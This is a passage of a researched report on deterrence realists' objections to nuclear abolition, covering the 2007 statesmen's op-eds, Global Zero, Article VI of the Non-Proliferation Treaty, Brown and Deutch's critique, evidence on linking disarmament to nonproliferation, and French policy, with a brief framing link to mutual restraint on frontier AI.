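# Deterrence realists' objections to abolishing nuclear weapons, and whether they apply to deep mutual restraint on AI

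## The 2007 proposal and the critics it drew

Full nuclear disarmament means that every state gives up its nuclear weapons. Governments considered it as early as 1946, when the Truman administration proposed international control of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. For decades afterwards, according to *Disarmament Redux* (2008), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, abolition was close to a taboo subject among American foreign-policy officials. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, called for it in 1999 at the age of 92, and hardly anyone responded. In January 2007 four former officials, including two former secretaries of state, made the same call in the Wall Street Journal. This time defenders of nuclear deterrence responded, arguing that rival states may be safer armed than disarmed. Their argument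 also bears on newer proposals that rival powers keep frontier AI far less capable than they could make it.

In this report, nuclear zero means a world in which no state holds an assembled nuclear weapon, although the knowledge and much of the industry needed to build one remain. Much of the later argument depends on the fact that they remain. A deterrence realist is a critic of nuclear zero who expects rivalry between states to last and thinks nuclear deterrence is the safer way to live with it.

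### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means trying to stop an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. On the standard account of the Cold War, the Soviet Union did not attack the American homeland because American missiles would have destroyed Soviet cities in return.

That threat does little to deter an attacker who can destroy the missiles first. Strategists therefore care less about how many weapons a state owns than about its second-strike capability, which is its ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first attack. A state with a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find keeps this capability even if every base on land is destroyed.

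Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking or arming first during a crisis. Two states that keep all their missiles at known, unprotected sites lack it, since whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground. Secure second-strike forces on both sides help create it, because each side then gains very little by going first.

Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to protect an ally with its nuclear weapons. The United States makes such a promise to Japan, which has none. This promise is harder to believe than a state's threat to retaliate for an attack on itself, because the protector has to risk its own cities to defend its ally's.

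### What the four statesmen argued

*A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) was written by George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state; William Perry, Bill Clinton's secretary of defense; Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford; and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. None of them had a record as a disarmer, and they began by conceding a good deal to their future critics, writing that nuclear weapons had been essential to international security during the Cold War as a means of deterrence. But they argued that circumstances had changed, so that reliance on the weapons was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective".

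They gave two main reasons, terrorism and the spread of weapons to more states. A terrorist group with no territory or population to protect can't be deterred by threats of retaliation. As for the spread of weapons, North Korea had just tested a bomb and Iran was enriching uranium. Washington and Moscow had survived their early mistakes and spent decades building safeguards against accidents, misjudgments and unauthorized launches. A new nuclear state would start without those safeguards or that experience. More nuclear states also means more relationships to keep stable, a point the four left implicit. Two states have one relationship, while nine have thirty-six, though only a few of those pairs are hostile.

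Even the experienced nuclear powers made mistakes. In their second op-ed, *Toward a Nuclear-Free World* (January 2008), the four recalled that a US Air Force plane had flown six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country in August 2007, and that for 36 hours nobody knew the warheads were missing.

These reasons make a strong case for guarding bombs and bomb material better, but a weaker one for abolishing the bombs, since a few small, well-guarded arsenals might give terrorists as little opportunity as none at all. To support abolition, the four also argued that disarmament by nuclear states makes it easier to stop others from acquiring the weapons, which may be called the linkage claim. If the leaders of the nuclear states pursued abolition together, Shultz and colleagues argued, their efforts to keep North Korea and Iran from becoming nuclear powers would carry more weight. Without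 the vision of zero, they wrote, other countries would not see the practical measures as fair or urgent. The linkage claim is an empirical claim about how other governments would react, and the op-ed's only evidence for it was the observation that non-nuclear states had grown sceptical of the nuclear powers' sincerity.

The practical programme had eight steps:

- changing the posture of deployed weapons to lengthen warning time, and so reduce the danger of an accidental or unauthorized launch;
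- substantial further cuts in the forces of every nuclear state;
- the elimination of short-range weapons designed for forward deployment;
- ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by the US Senate and by other key states;
- the highest possible security for all weapons and weapons-usable material, everywhere;
- control over uranium enrichment, with a guarantee that power reactors could still buy fuel at a reasonable price;
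- a worldwide halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, and the removal of weapons-usable uranium from civil trade and research sites;
- a renewed effort to settle the regional conflicts that give rise to new nuclear powers.

A government could complete the whole list and still own several hundred warheads. Abolition was a further goal, which states would approach in stages. In 2008, Shultz and colleagues were franker about how distant that goal was, comparing it to the top of a very tall mountain that nobody could yet see from below. Most of their requests were for near-term steps by Washington and Moscow, such as extending the verification provisions of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty before they lapsed in December 2009 and discarding Cold War plans for massive attack. They also wanted an international consensus on how to deter or respond to secret attempts to break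 out of agreements, but they did not say what the response would be.

Two later op-eds brought them closer still to their critics. All four pieces are in the collection *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. In the third, from January 2010, they asked for more money for the American weapons laboratories, arguing that the United States needed a reliable deterrent for as long as other countries had the bomb. In the fourth, from March 2011, they accepted that the American stockpile also had to reassure allies, and that Washington and Moscow could cut only so far if other states built up their arsenals. But they also pointed out that deterrence had not kept Soviet forces out of Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan, or prevented the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In their view it had been useful only against the most catastrophic scenarios, and the superpowers had been "diligent, professional,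 but also lucky". A defender of deterrence can accept nearly all of this, since preventing the most catastrophic scenarios is what the weapons are for, but will find it harder to accept that the superpowers were lucky.

### Global Zero and the Prague speech

The four never proposed a deadline, but the Global Zero campaign did. A hundred political, military, business and civic leaders met in Paris to launch it on 9 December 2008. Its launch statement (Global Zero, 2008) called for a binding, verifiable agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons "by a date certain". The United States and Russia, which then held 96 per cent of the world's 27,000 weapons, would make deep cuts first. The other nuclear states would then join them in phased reductions to zero, under a verification system and international management of the nuclear fuel cycle. Because Global Zero wanted a treaty requiring abolition,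 while the four treated it as a goal to guide the next few steps, the campaign needed to explain to its critics what would happen after the last warhead was gone.

The campaign also published a poll of 21 countries in which 76 per cent of respondents favoured such an agreement, including 77 per cent of Americans and 69 per cent of Russians. The question specified that all countries would be monitored to make sure they complied. That assumption is a large part of what the critics dispute, so the poll shows public support for a disarmament treaty that works but is little evidence that one could work.

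The launch statement listed President-elect Barack Obama among the leaders calling for elimination. He was more guarded in office. Speaking in Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons, but said the goal might not be reached in his lifetime. As long as the weapons existed, he said, the United States would keep an effective arsenal to deter its adversaries and defend its allies. His position was close to the four statesmen's and some distance from Global Zero's, since he endorsed elimination but set no date for it and kept the deterrent in the meantime.

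### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

Supporters of abolition often say that the nuclear powers have already promised it, citing Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures relating to... nuclear disarmament". The same sentence commits them to negotiate on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces.

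Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a duty to negotiate but sets no date for disarmament. Shultz and colleagues read it more strongly, as an agreement by the nuclear states to give up their weapons over time. The article also does not settle whether nuclear disarmament can go ahead alone or has to wait for general disarmament, an ambiguity that matters a great deal to French officials. In 1996 the judges of the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion, but an advisory opinion does not bind governments. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

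Many non-nuclear states nonetheless see the treaty as a bargain in which they agreed to forgo the bomb in return for Article VI. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described it in those terms in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), after the May 2026 review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

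### The critics

The people who objected to zero were a mixed company, and their objections do not all fit together.

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, and John Deutch, a director of central intelligence under Clinton, replied to the four in the same newspaper in November 2007. They argued that even a distant, aspirational goal of zero would do harm. French officials said zero might come one day, after the political conflicts that make states want nuclear weapons had eased. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense under Nixon and Ford, expected the United States to need a strong deterrent more or less permanently, partly because so many allies relied on it for protection.

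The two academics were more radical. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist and a founder of structural realism in international relations, thought nuclear weapons had made war between their owners very unlikely. He had argued since 1981 that their slow spread to more states might be good. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize for work on conflict and cooperation, suspected that disarmed states would race to rebuild their weapons in the next serious crisis.

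Waltz rejected the premise that had prompted the four to write, that more nuclear states meant more danger. Brown, Deutch and Schlesinger accepted it and wanted proliferation stopped as much as Shultz did, but they doubted that abolition would help. The French position makes abolition depend on a more peaceful world, whereas Waltz thought the weapons were a large part of why the great powers had been at peace. Schelling's objection would hold even if every state disarmed honestly and inspections worked perfectly. A reply to one critic therefore may not answer the others, and finding Waltz's views on proliferation alarming is not a reason to reject Schelling's objection.

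Few of the critics defended the size of the existing arsenals. Waltz thought a small force was enough if it could survive an attack, and by that standard most American and Russian warheads were surplus. France had already cut its own arsenal to about half its Cold War peak when its officials were arguing against abolition. Perry and Schlesinger, who disagreed about the goal of abolition, together led a commission on American nuclear posture that reported to Congress in 2009. It supported both further negotiated reductions with Russia and the investment in the laboratories that Shultz and colleagues endorsed the following year.

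The dispute is about the last step, from a few hundred warheads to none, which someone can think a mistake while strongly supporting deep cuts. A state that goes from 5,000 warheads to 300 can keep a second-strike capability if it hides or protects them well. A state that goes from 300 to none gives up that capability and is left with its ability to build weapons again and whatever confidence it has that its rivals have not kept a few.

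### Arsenals and limits in late 2026

SIPRI estimated that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620 (SIPRI country table, 2026). The total is less than half of what Global Zero cited in 2008 and is still falling, but only because the two largest powers are dismantling retired warheads; usable stockpiles grew by about 130 in a year (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. By then, Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). A few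 days later, Moscow said it would observe them anyway for as long as the United States did (Isachenkov, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, 2026). On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which the European Council on Foreign Relations called modest and non-committal (*From declaration to feasibility*, 2026). China still wants the other two to cut first (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks with Washington alone or with both powers (Коммерсантъ, *Рябков*, 2026). The Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that, as of 26 November, the three governments had not scheduled separate consultations on nuclear risks (Башинформ, *Ушаков*, 2026).

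## Brown and Deutch: is zero a useful goal even if it is distant?

Someone who thinks abolition is unrealistic might still see no harm in hoping for it. Harold Brown and John Deutch did see harm. Brown and Deutch (2007), in *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy*, agreed with the four statesmen that the United States should take the strongest possible measures against the spread of nuclear weapons, but argued that zero was counterproductive even as a distant aspiration. Their argument, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 19 November 2007, runs roughly as follows:

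1. A state that seeks nuclear weapons believes they will make it safer.
2. An American promise to disarm in the distant future does not directly change that belief, and neither does anything else the United States does to its own nuclear forces.
3. There is no realistic path to zero. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and a state that gave up its arsenal could hide a few weapons or keep the means to build some quickly.
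4. As long as serious political differences divide nations, American nuclear weapons deter opponents and protect the United States from intimidation. Adopting zero as a goal puts that benefit at risk.
5. The goal also obscures the reasons for and against other decisions, because officials start to judge them by what they contribute to abolition.
6. The goal therefore has costs and brings no progress against proliferation, so the United States should not adopt it even as an aspiration.

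The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the goal of zero does nothing to stop proliferation, even a small harm is reason enough to drop it, but if it helps, the benefit has to be weighed against the harm. In stating that premise, Brown and Deutch wrote that American nuclear policy would not "directly" influence a state that wanted the bomb, which leaves room for an indirect effect. American disarmament might persuade other governments to support inspections, sanctions and export controls against that state.

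The linkage claim therefore contains two claims that people often merge: that disarmament persuades would-be nuclear states to stop, and that it persuades third states to help stop them. In 2007 Shultz and colleagues mainly made the second. By 2011 they were merging the two, and wrote that reliance on nuclear weapons for deterrence was "encouraging, or at least excusing" their spread. If American policy encourages a foreign weapons programme, a different policy might have prevented it. A programme that American policy only excuses would have existed anyway, but the policy gives other governments a reason not to oppose it. Brown and Deutch argued that American policy does not encourage proliferation, but hardly discussed whether it excuses it.

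### What Brown and Deutch wanted instead

Brown and Deutch pointed out that South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina had abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, South Africa had dismantled a finished arsenal, former Soviet republics had sent the warheads on their territory to Russia, and Libya had renounced its programme during George W. Bush's presidency. They argued that each state acted because of a mixture of inducements and penalties, combined with a change in how it saw its own security. They did not credit American disarmament in any of these cases.

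Brown and Deutch therefore wanted Washington to negotiate directly with states that might give up the bomb, offering them economic, political and security arrangements, and to organise escalating sanctions against those that refused. They likened this approach to the Marshall Plan, and declarations about zero to the Kellogg-Briand Treaty of 1928, which outlawed war. They also called for tighter control of fissile material by supplier states, better security for weapons and material in Russia and elsewhere, and new controls on enriching uranium and on reprocessing spent fuel, which yields plutonium. They thought the United States could safely cut its stockpile, then more than 8,000 weapons, to the lowest number that deterrence required, and that it should not fund large programmes that suggested new roles for the weapons.

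Nearly all of this also appears among the four statesmen's eight steps, and a government could follow either list for many years before the difference affected what it did. But Brown and Deutch's case for cutting the American stockpile is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They wrote that cuts would "harmonize" nuclear weapons policy with the effort to discourage proliferation elsewhere. If nothing in American posture affects what other states do, it is hard to see what purpose this would serve. They may have meant that other governments would find American demands easier to accept, but then they were relying on the same indirect effect as the four.

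### Do would-be nuclear states take notice?

An early reply, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal*, dismissed the first premise as a tautology, arguing that any state that wants nuclear weapons thinks they will help it. But the premise can be false. Kori Schake, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, told a congressional hearing in August 2012 that motives vary widely by country and very often include prestige (House Armed Services Committee, *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, 2013). Schake was sceptical about linkage, but direct linkage is most likely to work when the motive is prestige. If governments want the bomb partly because great powers have it, great powers could make it less attractive by visibly losing interest in it.

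The Federation of American Scientists had a better objection to the second premise. Defenders of deterrence usually say that American nuclear weapons keep Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from building their own, which would mean that American policy strongly affects what other states decide. They also say that the United States must keep its weapons because other states have them. It seems odd that the United States should base its decisions on foreign arsenals while other states are not influenced by the American one. Brown and Deutch can answer part of this, because they were writing about states that already want the bomb. An American guarantee can reassure Japan without affecting North Korea.

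The Federation suggested an explanation for the rest of the asymmetry that is close to Brown and Deutch's own. On this account, India and Pakistan are mainly concerned with each other, while Iran and North Korea fear American conventional forces at least as much as American warheads. The Federation concluded that American nuclear weapons were therefore not a proper response to Iranian or North Korean ones. A defender of deterrence might answer that this does not follow, because a state can build a bomb out of fear of American aircraft and then use it to threaten Seoul.

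American conventional strength is also a problem for abolitionists. In 2008 Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, wrote to the Financial Times to oppose John Kerry's endorsement of a nuclear-free world. Kyl warned that more than 31 countries had American security guarantees, and that some would build their own nuclear weapons if they lost confidence in the American deterrent. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, replied in *A Rebuttal to Senator Kyl* (2008) that Kyl had confused deterrence with nuclear deterrence. He argued that the United States and its allies were rich and strong enough to protect themselves by other means if every state gave up its nuclear weapons. That might reassure Japan, but a weak state that fears an American invasion would take it to mean facing the strongest conventional forces on earth with nothing to offset them. Brown and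 Deutch had made the same point, that American conventional predominance would remain a strong motive for seeking the bomb whatever happened to the American nuclear arsenal.

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, found no statistical evidence that the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons (*US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, 2016). In a 2012 draft of the paper, which he submitted to the House Armed Services Committee, he estimated the risk that each non-nuclear state would begin exploring, pursuing or acquiring the bomb in each year from 1945 to 2000. He controlled for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, security guarantees, type of regime and economic openness. States with a rival and states with enough industry were more likely to seek weapons, but the number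 of American warheads made no detectable difference.

When he separated allies from other states, he found that states outside American alliances were slightly more likely to explore nuclear weapons when the American arsenal was smaller, which runs against the linkage claim. This result disappeared when he measured the arsenal in other ways, and he put little weight on it. He also found that allies were more likely to explore nuclear weapons while the United States was cutting its arsenal. With dozens of tests, a few such results will turn up by chance.

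The null result is weaker evidence than its thousands of observations would make it seem. Every country faces the same American arsenal in a given year, so 56 years of data contain at most 56 different arsenals. Kroenig also counted only seven acquisitions among non-allies and two among allies, Britain and France. These were too few for a regression, so he compared averages. Above all, the smallest arsenals in his data are from the late 1940s, when the United States was building weapons as fast as it could. The count rose from six warheads in 1945 to 31,255 in 1967, and Washington was not close to giving them up in any year of the data. We can learn something from the data about the effect of having 5,000 warheads rather than 20,000, but very little about how Iran or North Korea would respond to a world approaching zero.

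Still, the evidence on would-be nuclear states favours Brown and Deutch. Kroenig thought it hard to believe that Iran would have abandoned its nuclear ambitions because the United States limited itself to 1,000 deployed strategic warheads instead of 1,550, and abolitionists rarely claim that it would. Perkovich has moved some way towards Brown and Deutch's emphasis on the sources of insecurity. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (2025), which he wrote with Yoshida and Nishida, argues that governments should now concentrate more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons.

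### Do other states help more?

The claim about third states rests on fairness. Perkovich told Kyl that American "chest-thumping" about a double standard, under which the United States kept its weapons and punished others for seeking them, made it harder to rally support against Iran. He wrote that charges of hypocrisy and neo-colonialism might be rebuttable, but they were politically potent in many of the countries whose votes the United States needed. The Federation of American Scientists imagined China privately telling North Korea that nuclear weapons were unacceptable, and suggested that the advice would carry more weight from a country that had just given up its own. That may be true, although China's influence over North Korea surely comes more from trade than from the example it sets.

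Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has made the fullest case, in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009). He objected to the usual picture of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade in which nuclear states disarm and the others accept inspections. He argued that non-nuclear states also have duties, because Article VI binds every party to negotiate. They should help pay for verification research and accept international control of enrichment and reprocessing, since nuclear states are unlikely to give up their last weapons while dozens of others could quickly make bomb material. On this view, each side's restraint helps make the other's possible.

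Sagan also criticised officials who disowned the American half of the bargain. He quoted Deutch, who had written in 2005 that Washington had been "unwise" to commit itself under Article VI to disarmament, a goal it had no intention of pursuing. That commitment weakens the 2007 op-ed, in which Brown and Deutch wrote as though the United States were deciding whether to adopt a new aspiration, when it had already signed up to one in 1968. Revealing that you never meant to keep a promise can affect the people who relied on it quite differently from declining to make one.

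Sagan's main evidence comes from the treaty's review conferences, held every five years. The 2005 conference, under the Bush administration, produced no agreed document, but the 2010 conference did, after Obama's Prague speech, a new American nuclear strategy and the signing of New START. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Sagan took this result, the Nuclear Security Summit of April 2010 and new UN sanctions on Iran as signs that progress on disarmament brings progress against proliferation.

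He gave details in written testimony for the 2012 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. Harald Müller, a scholar who served on the German delegation, had analysed the speeches at the 2010 conference. Only Iran and Cuba criticised Obama's nuclear initiatives, a third of the parties praised the new American strategy, and nearly all of those surveyed praised New START. When Iran tried to derail the conference in its third week, Egypt restrained it on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Egypt and Brazil then appear to have pressed Tehran to accept the final text. Müller was in a position to see this. It is the kind of help from third states that the linkage claim predicts.

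To get Egypt's help, however, Washington also had to support a conference Egypt wanted on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Sagan thought that Brazil, South Africa and others would have refused the final document without the change in American policy, but he could not show how much of Egypt's help came from the Prague speech and how much from the concession. The document only "encourages" states to accept the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol. The later review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed document.

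On sanctions, Sagan argued that consultations over the new American strategy had strengthened moderates in Moscow. In 2007 Vladimir Putin was complaining about the lack of progress on arms control, and Russia was preparing to sell Iran its S-300 air defence system. By 2010 Russia had changed its arms sales to Iran and supported sanctions. But Russia had also gained a treaty limiting American forces, so this may have been an ordinary bargain between two powers, with little connection to abolition. The Security Council was also less united than in 2006, when its first sanctions resolution on Iran passed unanimously. In June 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions resolution and Lebanon abstained, even though Brazil had helped to isolate Iran at the review conference only weeks before.

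Two smaller cases deserve more attention than they usually get. At the 2010 conference Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, announced that his country would ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He gave American disarmament steps as a reason, citing New START and parts of the new American strategy. Indonesia's parliament ratified the treaty in December 2011, though the country was not close to building a bomb. In June 2011 the 46 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which export nuclear technology, tightened their rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment, with cooperation from Brazil and South Africa. Buyers now had to accept the Additional Protocol or, for the time being, a regional system of accounting and control. The regional option suited Brazil and Argentina because they already ran such a system.

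Sagan reported mixed results. Britain adopted a nuclear policy much like Obama's, and Russia's doctrine became slightly more restrained, but he found no movement in France, China, India or Pakistan. He thought the American recommitment to disarmament was necessary to win help that required sacrifice from many non-nuclear states, but far from sufficient.

Critics thought even this too generous. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, told the same hearing that three and a half years of Obama's policy had produced no evidence for linkage, and that Washington was getting less cooperation than before on some matters. Another reply, the New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, granted that American policy had improved the atmosphere of the treaty reviews but denied that this had changed any government's position. Its main example was the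 Non-Aligned Movement, which unanimously endorsed Iran's reading of the treaty at its 2012 meeting in Tehran, two years after Egypt had kept the bloc from supporting Iran. French officials also had doubts about linkage.

Kroenig tested the behaviour of third states as well as would-be nuclear ones. In his draft he collected 375 votes by 75 countries on 25 Security Council resolutions about proliferation, and found no relation between the size of the American arsenal and how countries voted. He also found no relation between arsenal size and which states supplied others with sensitive nuclear technology, except that after 1968 such transfers were less common when the American arsenal was larger, the opposite of what linkage predicts. South Korea, for example, bought 9.4 per cent of its oil from Iran when it was deciding in 2012 whether to join an embargo on Iranian oil, and Kroenig doubted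 that its leaders considered the size of the American arsenal.

That is surely right about South Korea, but South Korea is an American ally, and the fairness argument concerns countries like Egypt, Indonesia and Brazil. The voting data are also limited, because diplomats usually bargain over a resolution before voting and weaken the text until enough governments can accept it. If resentment of the nuclear powers led to weaker sanctions, the number of yes votes would not show it. Kroenig wrote that he could not definitively rule out a relationship.

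Jeffrey Knopf (2012), of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, collected the possible arguments for and against a link between disarmament and nonproliferation in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, and sorted them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. In his summary of the article for the Belfer Center, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he explains that non-nuclear governments care less about how many warheads exist than about signs that the nuclear states intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. Ratifying the test ban would therefore impress them more than retiring old warheads. Knopf found the best reason to expect a link in research on fairness. People who think someone has broken a bargain with them often withhold cooperation even when doing so hurts them, and governments may do the same when nuclear states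 that neglect Article VI ask them to accept new inspections.

Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would, on balance, strengthen support for nonproliferation, but that the effect was likely to be modest. His method can't establish more than that, because he compared the logic of competing arguments and did not measure what governments did. Part of his case is that the "no linkage" view can't hold for every country, since India, for instance, cites China's bomb as a reason for its own. But India would presumably want China to actually disarm, and would take little comfort from a distant Chinese aspiration to do so.

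More recent events fit both sides' theories. A Quincy Institute brief notes that arms control agreements have ended without replacements and that Russia and China have gone from supporting sanctions against proliferators to obstructing them. A believer in linkage would expect cooperation against proliferation to collapse along with disarmament. A realist would say that worsening relations between the great powers caused both to collapse, and the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

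Defenders of the goal of zero face a further difficulty, because the evidence that third states respond to disarmament mostly shows that they respond to partial steps. The delegates in 2010 gave their warmest praise to New START, which only limited the two largest arsenals, and Indonesia's minister cited the treaty too. Brown and Deutch welcomed cuts of that kind. Nobody has measured how much the promise of zero adds. Knopf's account suggests it should add something if other governments believe it, because it shows them where the steps are meant to lead.

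### Does a distant goal do any harm?

If the goal brings a modest benefit at most, whether it is useful depends on how much harm it does. Perkovich answered the premise that there is no realistic path to zero by saying that serious advocates did not expect to get there soon. They wanted to pursue zero to test whether states could create the necessary conditions for security, verification and enforcement. The United States would not disarm while nuclear threats remained, so it would still have its weapons if the test failed. This is a good argument if pursuing the goal does little harm, but Brown and Deutch thought the goal could weaken deterrence and distort other decisions.

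The Federation of American Scientists complained that Brown and Deutch had never explained what the weapons deterred, or whom. It argued that the size of an arsenal should depend on what an enemy could hope to gain by attacking. The stakes between today's powers are much smaller than in the Cold War, so ten weapons might be enough, or twenty to be safe. But the number also depends on whether the weapons would survive a first attack, and an enemy might be able to destroy twenty. The Federation ended by offering to wait a year before asking for zero again if the United States cut its arsenal to a dozen or so weapons. It was therefore disputing how low to go, and did not answer Brown and Deutch's objection to zero.

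The Federation had a stronger argument about the burden of proof. Thousands of Russian and American warheads on high alert are dangerous, yet Brown and Deutch treated existing deterrence as the safe option and abolition as the gamble. The Federation also pointed out that terrorists would most likely get a bomb by stealing a weapon or its material from a state, so national arsenals affect the risk of nuclear terrorism even from groups that no threat can deter.

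The first of Brown and Deutch's two examples of distorted decisions was the test ban. They expected supporters of abolition to insist on a universal and permanent ban and to reject a five-year renewable one, which Congress and reluctant states like India, Israel and Pakistan might accept. Yet Shultz and colleagues had already asked in January 2007 for a bipartisan process in the Senate that would "provide for periodic review". A periodic review is weaker than a ban that lapses unless states renew it, but asking for one suggests that the goal of zero had not made them unwilling to bargain.

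The other example was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the Bush administration wanted to substitute for existing warheads. The administration said it would permit a smaller stockpile, keep the weapons safe and reliable, and preserve the laboratories' design skills. Engineers might be able to certify it without a test explosion, though Brown and Deutch expected debate about that. They took no position on whether to build it, but argued that the government should decide based on what the American force needed, not on whether the warhead brought a nuclear-free world nearer.

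The four statesmen's op-ed of January 2010 comes close to following this advice. It relied on a technical study by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on defence. JASON had found that engineers could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with methods like those already in use, but it worried that the laboratories were losing expertise. Although the four wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, they asked for stable funding to preserve that expertise. They also said the government should depart from its existing approach when a safe and effective deterrent required it, and that national defence would always come before other priorities.

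They also argued that confidence in the weapons becomes more important as their number falls, and that a disarmed world would need the same scientists for verification. In March 2011 they moved further towards the critics and came very close to Brown and Deutch's first premise. They acknowledged that a nuclear-armed neighbour or weak conventional forces could make the bomb seem relevant to a state's security, and that some governments would keep relying on it unless someone addressed the regional conflicts behind their fears.

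The four conceded that the United States needs a working deterrent while others have nuclear weapons, and that insecurity drives proliferation. They did not concede that the goal of zero is harmful. They endorsed abolition and then lobbied for the weapons laboratories, which counts against the prediction that the goal would weaken deterrence. But if non-nuclear governments judge the nuclear powers by whether they seem to be keeping their weapons indefinitely, as Knopf reports, then the steady investment in the laboratories that reassures critics at home gives those governments a reason to doubt the promise of zero, and the benefit of that promise depends on their believing it.

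## Security before disarmament: the French and alliance objections

French officials also doubted that disarmament would change minds in Tehran or Pyongyang, but their main objection was that states keep nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, so the threats have to diminish before the weapons can go. American defenders of deterrence made a related argument on behalf of the allies that the United States protects. Both groups could endorse a world without nuclear weapons, as France eventually did in careful language, and still say that it had to wait.

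### What French officials said

President Nicolas Sarkozy set out the French position in Cherbourg on 21 March 2008, at the presentation of a new missile submarine, *Le Terrible*. In his speech, *Discours de M. le Président de la République* (Sarkozy, 2008), he announced that France would cut the aircraft, missiles and warheads of its air-based nuclear force by a third. This would leave France with fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum, and he said it had no others in reserve. He described the French principle as strict sufficiency, which means keeping the arsenal at the lowest level the strategic situation allows.

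Sarkozy then warned against naivety. Disarmament had to rest on reciprocity, he said, and he asked the nuclear powers to commit themselves to a plan before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2010. It had eight points:

- ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, starting with China and the United States;
- the dismantling of all nuclear test sites, in a way that other countries could observe;
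- immediate negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons;
- a moratorium on producing that material in the meantime;
- transparency measures among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises;
- negotiations on a treaty banning short- and intermediate-range ground-to-ground missiles;
- universal acceptance of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles;
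- efforts in every other field of disarmament.

A government could carry out this plan without dismantling any warheads. France had already done much of it by ratifying the test ban, dismantling its Pacific test site, scrapping its ground-to-ground nuclear missiles and closing its plants for making weapons material, so in practice reciprocity meant that other states should catch up with France.

The speech never mentions abolition. In *France and Nuclear Disarmament* (2008), Bruno Tertrais noted this omission as a clear difference from the British position and wrote that France did not consider complete nuclear disarmament an end in itself. Tertrais, a researcher at the Paris think tank Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, explained French policy to foreign readers in several articles, but he did not speak for the government.

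Gérard Errera, the most senior official in the foreign ministry, was blunter when he opened the Global Zero conference in Paris on 8 December 2008. He told the campaign's supporters not to be naive, because eliminating more weapons would not persuade countries that violate their commitments to start respecting them. Like Brown and Deutch, Errera was rejecting the direct form of the linkage claim. In September 2009, a few months after Obama's Prague speech, Sarkozy spoke at the United Nations. Journé writes in *France's Nuclear Stance* that Sarkozy's address reaffirmed the French view that deterrence is still the most effective way to oppose proliferation, or at least to protect against it.

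France did shift its language slightly. In July 2009 Sarkozy and the other G8 leaders committed to "creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons". *France and Nuclear Abolition* (Tertrais 2009) reports that Paris saw this wording as a milestone in reconciling its position with those of London and Washington. The wording probably suited French officials because it commits governments to work on the conditions without setting a date for eliminating the weapons.

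### Insurance against a threat nobody can foresee

Sarkozy called the deterrent the nation's life insurance and denied that France kept it for prestige or rank. He accepted that France faced no risk of invasion over the next fifteen years. But he warned that other arsenals were growing, Iran was extending the range of its missiles, and new technology might create unforeseen threats.

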